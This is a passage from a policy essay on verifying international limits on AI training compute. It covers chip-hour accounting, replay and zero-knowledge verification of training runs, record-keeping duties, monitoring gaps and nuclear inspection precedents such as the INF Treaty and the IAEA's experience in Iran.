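Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 percent overhead to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the chips perform their additions in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. The researchers measured that part on a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, and a server with eight H100s. The overhead rose from 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent for 8,192, so it might be higher when training on longer texts. They estimated that hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

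Their test also left out tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication. Large runs commonly use it, and fixing the order of its additions cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent in the researchers' benchmarks. They think custom software could avoid most of that loss, but until somebody writes it, 10 percent is not a safe upper limit for a frontier run.

The operator would also keep the weights from the most recent 100 steps. Each copy of a 405-billion-weight model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies would take up 81 terabytes. That is modest for a large data center, but it covers only a thousandth of a run with 100,000 steps. Keeping the weights from every step would take 81,000 terabytes, or 5,400 drives of 15 terabytes each. An inspector who arrived eight months later could challenge a random step only if the operator had kept all those weights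 or could reconstruct the step exactly from ordinary checkpoints. Alternatively, the verifier could audit each group of steps before the operator deletes its weights, but would then have to take part throughout the run.

The design so far covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

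Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification. They list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how each weight affects the error. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, even for a model with a million weights. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Despite its title, the paper argues that verification is feasible but does not yet demonstrate it.

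### Work that nobody recorded

The sampling formula applies only to segments in the record. If the operator omits a prohibited run from otherwise true records, f is zero and every check passes, however many the verifier makes. To find such a run, the verifier needs to sample from a list that the operator doesn't control, such as the list of chips in Shavit's design or the list of captured traffic in Cankaya's.

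Compute accounting, described earlier, is meant to close this gap by subtracting verified work from a site's total chip-hours. The site in the earlier example had 10,000 H100s and a suspected run within the past eight months. Its chips provided about 58.4 million chip-hours in that time. Suppose the operator has records for 50 million of them, and 300 random checks find nothing wrong. That leaves 8.4 million chip-hours unrecorded. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 1 percent of the records could still be false, which adds 0.5 million. At 90 percent utilization, the resulting 8.9 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.9 × 10^25 operations, so the verifier can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP at the site but not one of 10^25.

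Re-execution also makes the accounting more accurate, because the verifier no longer has to guess how efficiently the chips did the declared work. An exact replay depends on details such as the type of chip, the software, the number of queries processed together, and how the chips divided the work, and the verifier can use these details to calculate how long the work should have taken. Cankaya proposes simulating the hardware in this way and comparing the result with the hardware's actual output, but leaves the specifics to unpublished work by others.

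Chips that the operator declares idle need a different check. The verifier can send random numbers to fill their unused memory, then ask for the values at random positions and time the answers. A server's own memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the values from another server takes one or two microseconds. A slow answer therefore suggests that the numbers are stored elsewhere and that the memory holds something the operator didn't declare.

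This would have to cover nearly the whole site, because the weights and optimizer state of a trillion-weight model take up about 12 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 150 H100s. That is 1.5 percent of the 10,000 in the building. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, during which they can't do other work. The verifier would still need Shavit's directory to account for chips at other sites.

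### What exists and what is still an estimate

Each of these designs combines working technology with parts that nobody has built.

| Part | Built or measured | Estimated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots in firmware | Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards | AI chips that take the snapshots, and a way to recognize training |
| Re-execution of training | Published protocols, attacks on them, and tests that detect those attacks | A method that resists an operator who knows the true history and can outspend the original run |
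| Exact replay of inference | A software demonstration on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights | Replay that is fast enough for routine audits |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, and a programmable switch from Rice University that removes hidden signals from traffic | A fixed-logic version, and an open design that hashes 400 gigabits per second |
| Sealed auditing room | Nuclear inspection equipment that analyzes secret warhead measurements and shows only a pass or fail | A version that can re-run AI workloads |
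| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for inference and for single fine-tuning steps, up to 13 billion weights | A proof of full training, and the estimate of 36 months |
| Memory checks | Early experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering company | Telling one server's memory from another's by timing over a network |

The taps are closest to deployment, since Cankaya intends them to fit existing data centers and use mainly off-the-shelf parts. Cankaya requires the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has yet measured the cost of a complete installation.

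Shavit suggests that companies start now by publishing hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and helping one another check them with simple tests. This requires no new hardware. A company that did so could still have trained other models in secret, but it could no longer change its account of the runs it had disclosed.

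## Treaty terms that do not depend on leftover traces

A company that publishes hashes of its training runs chooses which runs to include. A treaty can remove that choice by requiring every large operator to create evidence as it works. The treaty can also define violations so that inspectors rarely need to reconstruct past activity. Operators would often object most to the terms that would help inspectors most.

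### Starting before the limits apply

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. They first exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors visited the bases in the summer of 1988 to check the lists. An AI treaty could begin with a similar baseline count of chips. But inspectors in 1988 could still count missiles built in 1985, while a chip holds no record of the models it trained in earlier years. A baseline visit would show what each site could do from then on, but very little about what it had already done. If a limit on training took effect on the day of the visit and the monitoring equipment arrived six months later, inspectors could not check those six months.

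Negotiators could avoid this by bringing the monitoring into force first and the limit later. In between, operators could report faults without fear of accusation, and the verifier could measure how often its equipment raises false alarms. MIRI's *Summary*, from the research institute where Cankaya works, suggests giving verifiers temporary access to sample workloads so that they learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are innocent. Verifiers could have that access during this trial period.

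Nuclear arms control offers good precedent for building up verification in stages. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort, so a treaty signed soon would have to begin with simpler duties such as declarations and chip counts.

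The drawback is that operators would know the deadline, so every developer would have a reason to finish its largest runs before the limit applied. In six months, a site with 100,000 H100s running at 35 percent utilization could do about 5.5 × 10^26 operations, enough for five runs of 10^26 FLOP. Starting the tests before anyone signs would shorten that period. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's verification system. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, which could begin as national or unofficial exercises.

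### Models from before the deadline

Once a limit takes effect, an operator caught with a very large undeclared model can claim it finished training the model before then. An inspector usually can't disprove this, because a developer can train a new model on old data.

With a register of existing models, inspectors would not need to work out when a model was trained. On the day the limit took effect, each operator would hand over a hash of every model above an agreed size. After that, anyone holding a model of that size would need either a matching hash in the register or a record of a permitted run. An inspector who found the file could compute its hash in minutes. Operators couldn't register hashes for models they planned to train later, because nobody can construct a new model to match an existing hash.

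Even a list of hashes could reveal how many models a government's military has. To hide the number, the government could combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, pad the tree with random files, and hand over only the root. The padding wouldn't harm the verifier, since the operator couldn't replace a random file with a model afterwards.

Variants are harder to track because changing a single weight changes the hash, and developers constantly fine-tune and compress their models. Operators would therefore also have to record how they derived each variant from a registered model. The verifier could supplement those records with lineage tests and keep its own list of publicly available models. These measures would not help with a model that inspectors never find.

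Negotiators would also have to decide how to treat a half-finished run. Suppose an operator has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model when a limit of 10^26 takes effect. If the limit covers the model's whole history, the operator may add only 10^25 more, but the verifier has to rely on the operator's own account of the first 9 × 10^25. If the limit covers only later compute, the operator can finish with a model that took nearly twice the limit. The second rule favors whoever trained most before the deadline, but it is much easier to enforce because every operation the verifier has to count takes place under monitoring.

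Either way, states that are behind would complain that the leaders had kept their advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same problem. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and other members have resented the distinction ever since. It was at least clear which states had met that condition, because nuclear explosions are easy to detect.

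### When a missing record is the breach

If a treaty required operators to keep logs, an inspector who asked for the logs and didn't get them could establish a breach without knowing what they had contained. Daley's hypothetical agreement would use national law to require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to generate tamper-evident records, which a joint technical secretariat would compare with chip inventories. Baker and colleagues add that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, whether or not anyone could prove a prohibited run.

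Financial regulators can already penalize firms for failing to keep records without showing that the missing records hid another offense. Since 2021, American agencies have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on banks and brokers that failed to keep private messages in which their staff discussed business.

The European Union's AI Act is a closer precedent in subject matter. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training process, including compute and training time, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for ignoring a request for documents or supplying misleading ones. Most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. For high-risk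 systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

A treaty could borrow the ten-year period, but the six-month one would be too short for an inspector who arrived eight months after a run. The Act also leaves out much of what she would need. The automatic logs cover the use of a finished system, and the training documentation is a summary by the developer, required only if the developer puts the model on the European market. A treaty would have to cover the underlying records, such as job schedules, checkpoints and changes to the chip inventory, and require the operator to lodge hashes of them outside its control as the work proceeds. South Africa's daily plant records were useful because the operators made them at the time, before anyone knew that inspectors would want them.

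Cost is a weak objection to requiring developers to keep records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' prompts for a month adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them, and by the same arithmetic two years would add about half a percent. Saving a 12-terabyte checkpoint every hour of a 60-day run would produce about 17,300 terabytes, which would require roughly $780,000 of drives at the price they assume. At their rental price of $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $158 million, slightly more than the IAEA's verification budget for 2022.

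Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping data. Customers' prompts can include medical records or classified material, and some AI companies promise not to keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could store their own data and small customers could be exempt. The verifier could also pick a small random sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the contents, so that the operator need keep only that sample. They also suggest keeping data for only a few days if the checks turn up no discrepancies. That protects customers, but the verifier would permanently lose any data it had not checked by then. It would be reasonable to keep job schedules and checkpoints for years and customers' text for days, with frequent checks on the text before it is deleted.

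Honest operators also lose records when disks fail, so a treaty has to tolerate some missing records. A fixed limit in chip-hours per operator works better than a percentage, which would allow larger hidden runs at larger sites. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a tolerance of 1 percent covers 8.8 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 90 percent utilization. At a site with a million chips, it would cover a run of 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The penalty also has to grow with the number of chip-hours missing. If the penalty for missing records were lighter than the penalty for admitting to a prohibited run, a violator would destroy the records.

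### Continuity of knowledge

Monitoring equipment sometimes stops working, and nuclear inspectors have long dealt with this. They use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of an item, kept by seals, cameras or inspectors' presence. If an inspector measures the uranium in a container, seals it, and finds the seal intact a year later, she can rely on the old measurement. If the seal is broken, the IAEA usually measures everything again. It describes this as "time consuming and costly", but it works as long as the material is still there.

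Inspectors sometimes can't reconstruct what happened during a gap in monitoring. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had used to monitor its nuclear program under the 2015 agreement. IAEA (2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran chose to show them, but they couldn't work out how many others its factories had made and moved elsewhere in the meantime. Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, telling its Board before the removal that Iran's failure to give access to the equipment had already eroded his confidence.

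After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA also lost track of the enriched uranium. Iran International's *IAEA says inspections hinge on Iran's overdue report* notes that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. More than a year after the bombing, inspectors still couldn't say where 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent was, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية»: الغموض يحيط بمخزون إيران النووي* points out that a break in the record is not evidence that anyone moved or used the material.

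The agency words its conclusions accordingly. In November 2026 it reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Its Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. The agency has also kept asking for access, including a request in February 2026 to check the uranium at Isfahan after satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored it (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors checked the power plant at Bushehr in September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), but by November Iran had still not let them into the bombed sites. Grossi was proposing "gradual, technical steps" back to normal inspections, while Iran said they could not resume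 until the United States lifted its military threat.

If inspectors lost track of the chips at a data center, they could count them again, but they could not fill a gap in the record of what the chips computed, because computation leaves nothing to measure afterward. In this respect, chip-hours are more like the centrifuges Iran made after 2022 than like uranium in a sealed container, which inspectors can measure again.

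Suppose the monitoring equipment at a site with 100,000 H100s fails for ten days. The capacity formula gives the most computation the gap could hide. At 35 percent utilization, the chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over ten days (864,000 seconds). That is about three times the European threshold and a little under a third of 10^26.

| Length of gap | 10,000 H100s at 35 percent | 10,000 H100s at 90 percent | 100,000 H100s at 35 percent | 100,000 H100s at 90 percent |
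|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.0 × 10^23 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 days | 3.0 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 9.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |

With 16-bit arithmetic, one ten-day gap in monitoring at this site could not hide a complete run of 10^26 FLOP. But training software can stop at a checkpoint and resume weeks later, so an operator could spread the run over several gaps. At 35 percent utilization, four ten-day gaps in a year would be enough. A treaty that excused each gap separately would therefore let an operator complete the run by training only while the monitoring equipment was down.

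The simplest remedy is to assume the operator spent all unmonitored time on one training run, and to deduct that time from an annual allowance. If the allowance is a tenth of a 10^26 threshold, it equals 3.1 million chip-hours at 90 percent utilization, or about 31 hours a year for the whole site, so the monitoring equipment would have to work 99.6 percent of the time. If the site had two independent sets of equipment and each failed 2 percent of the time, both would be down together for only about three and a half hours a year. A power cut might disable both sets at once, but it would probably stop the chips as well.

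Operators would object to being charged for failures of the verifier's equipment, and sometimes they would be right. A treaty could waive the charge if independent readings, such as those from a power meter outside the building, showed that the chips were idle during the gap. If the chips were busy, the cause of the failure doesn't affect what they might have computed.

### Watching the gate and limiting chips

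The INF Treaty also provides a model for monitoring a site without entering it. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory was allowed to assemble a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans needed to know which missile was leaving. Baker describes the method, called portal monitoring. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, with advance notice. A fence with sensors, or cameras and lights, covered the rest of the perimeter. At the exits, inspectors measured and weighed the cargo, and used an X-ray scanner when they had to.

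Portal monitoring would suit chips well. An eight-chip H100 server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so an operator that wanted 10,000 extra chips for three months would have to move about 1,250 servers in and out through the gate. Inspectors would therefore know how many chips the site had held all year, which a single visit can't establish. Portal monitoring would do little to stop someone from taking a model out, since the weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, and tracking network traffic would require taps.

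If inspectors can count chips reliably, negotiators might prefer to limit the chips instead of what operators do with them. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on computing power needs no checks on use. The verifier only has to confirm that nobody owns large undeclared clusters, without asking operators to explain their workloads or trying to tell training from inference.

A cap on chips per site would severely restrict commercial AI. To prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year at 90 percent utilization, it would have to limit a site to about 3,500 H100s, while companies serve customers with hundreds of thousands. A cap would also only delay a violator, since the same 3,500 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP soon after the year ended. Very low caps would affect ordinary consumers too. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s, so fewer than 300 would match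 the 91 H100s that could break the strictest proposed training limit within a year.

A less drastic version would let operators keep their chips but restrict how they connect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and links out of it that are fast enough to carry text but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access to install and check the links but would not see any code. One group of 128 H100s could do at most about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 90 percent utilization, so finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in a year would take 28 groups working together over the slow links. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and reinforcement learning already needs less of it, so negotiators would have to revise the permitted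 speed. Even so, this seems better than a cap for chips that do serve customers. The verifier could then concentrate on the chips outside the groups.

### Undeclared sites and challenge inspections

A cap or a gate does not help at a site that inspectors don't know about. Before the 1990s, the IAEA's standard agreements covered only the facilities that states declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons, and did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors regularly checked other buildings. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access. Baker reports no known major failures under the stronger system, but it has faced few known attempts to cheat, and any undetected violations would not be counted.

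An AI treaty could repeat the early mistake of nuclear inspections by monitoring declared data centers closely and relying on trust for everything else. According to Baker, the IAEA finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and it apparently has no substitute for them. A treaty could protect this intelligence gathering by prohibiting interference with satellites and other national monitoring. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from a database at Uppsala University. All ten clauses against interference and all seven against concealment were in bilateral treaties, so a multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would have no precedent among those 33.

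A challenge inspection, which lets the verifier demand access to almost any location, is the traditional way to follow up a tip. It would still be valuable for AI because an undeclared cluster is a large physical object. Inspectors who find 10,000 undeclared chips have established a violation without knowing what the chips computed. They can also check declared sites for tampering with the monitoring equipment and catch a training run in progress.

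Speed matters when inspectors are trying to catch a training run in progress. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 13 to 33 days, depending on utilization, so a challenge procedure that took two months would miss it. With 10,000 H100s, the run would take at least four months, and the same procedure might catch it. Nuclear inspections can take place on as little as 24 hours' notice.

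Governments don't like to request inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, went more than two decades without requesting a single challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request one when a great power protects the suspect. They propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

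Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. If each of 1,000 monitored sites had a detector that raised a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days, the inspectorate would face 365 false alarms a year. Kimpson and colleagues found that rate in their simulations of building power. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so this is manageable if most alarms lead only to a question, but much less so if each requires a team of AI specialists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI.

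For this and other reasons, they recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backstop. Their data show that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. This shows what negotiators chose, but not whether it worked better. The pattern may also be largely due to how well cameras and seismometers work for monitoring nuclear material and explosions. A stronger reason to monitor AI continuously is that most of the evidence exists only while the chips are running.

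### Who has to prove what

If the verifier had to prove that a prohibited run took place, as a prosecutor has to prove a crime, a careful violator would almost always avoid being found in violation. By contrast, Baker explains that the IAEA can report a state when it cannot verify that the state is complying, a principle summed up as "guilty until verified innocent". In practice, the agency reports selectively and seems to wait until it has fairly clear evidence of something serious.

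Putting the burden of proof on the operator makes sense because the operator controls the records. But an open-ended burden would be unfair, since nobody can prove that they never trained a model anywhere. A hostile government could also keep demanding more proof until the other side refused, then treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.

It might be better to divide the burden of proof. The treaty would list the records that each operator must produce. If the operator produces them and they pass the agreed checks, the verifier must present new evidence before demanding more. If the operator fails to produce them, the verifier may presume that the missing chip-hours went into a prohibited run. American federal courts are more cautious about this kind of presumption, and may tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive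 its opponent of them. Intent would be nearly impossible to establish between rival states, so a treaty should make the presumption depend on the number of chip-hours missing.

An operator could still be unlucky. That is a good reason to let the presumption lead to closer inspection before it leads to punishment.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that a verifier could use. They would work as follows for the site with the ten-day gap.

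The verifier first asks for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts. The operator might produce a repair ticket for the monitoring equipment. If that doesn't settle the matter, the verifier conducts a focused investigation, sampling more of the site's records, interviewing more of its staff and searching its storage. Acting quickly would help, because an operator that had trained a model during the monitoring gap would still have to keep it, move it or continue training it, and the repaired taps would capture any large transfer from then on.

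The next checks are more intrusive. The verifier's computers might release more than a pass or fail, or its staff might read the operator's code directly, which would break the confidentiality that the rest of the system protects. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause. For 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, that would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. A pause makes sense if the verifier thinks a run is still going on, but it adds little once the equipment is working again.

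Finally, the enforcing states could impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability. Without that option, an operator could arrange a series of gaps, each with a plausible excuse, and never be penalized. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

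Agreeing on consequences in advance matters more here than it did for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA can refer a state to the Security Council, whose members then decide what to do. The United States and China are the most likely parties to an AI treaty, and each can veto any resolution against itself. Even without a veto, a referral may not restore access. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" two months after its referral, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Consequences that each party can apply on its own would be more credible, although each party could also abuse them.

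### Secrecy, and whether less would be enough

The most serious objection to this monitoring is that it would also collect intelligence. Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A government also has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future AI systems. If it restricts access for these reasons, the other side has more doubts and demands more access. Daley thinks better analysis could make this cycle worse.

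The Votkinsk inspectors show that rivals can accept a permanent foreign presence, but they stayed outside the building, and a data center may run commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips. Daley argues that the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, though he says it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve that against a hostile state. The treaty could reduce the risk of leaks by requiring the operator to keep its records for years and the verifier to keep only hashes, deleting everything else after each audit. States could also do their most sensitive work in separate facilities too small for the treaty to cover, but that would limit the scale of the work.

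Some researchers think simpler arrangements could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that wide physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and MIRI says states could begin inspections and install cameras almost immediately. Whistleblower programs and interviews also need little preparation. Even an imperfect system can deter violations, because a violator has to get past every layer without knowing which one will fail.

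These are good arguments for starting before the technology is perfect, but weaker arguments for doing without records. Inspectors with complete access to a building can count every chip and question every employee, but they can't observe past computation. The early nuclear system also had more time to catch violations. Baker notes that governments discovered the secret weapons programs it missed, or states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. Those programs took years, while a large training run can finish in a month. If inspectors get wide access only after suspicion arises, the model may already be complete.
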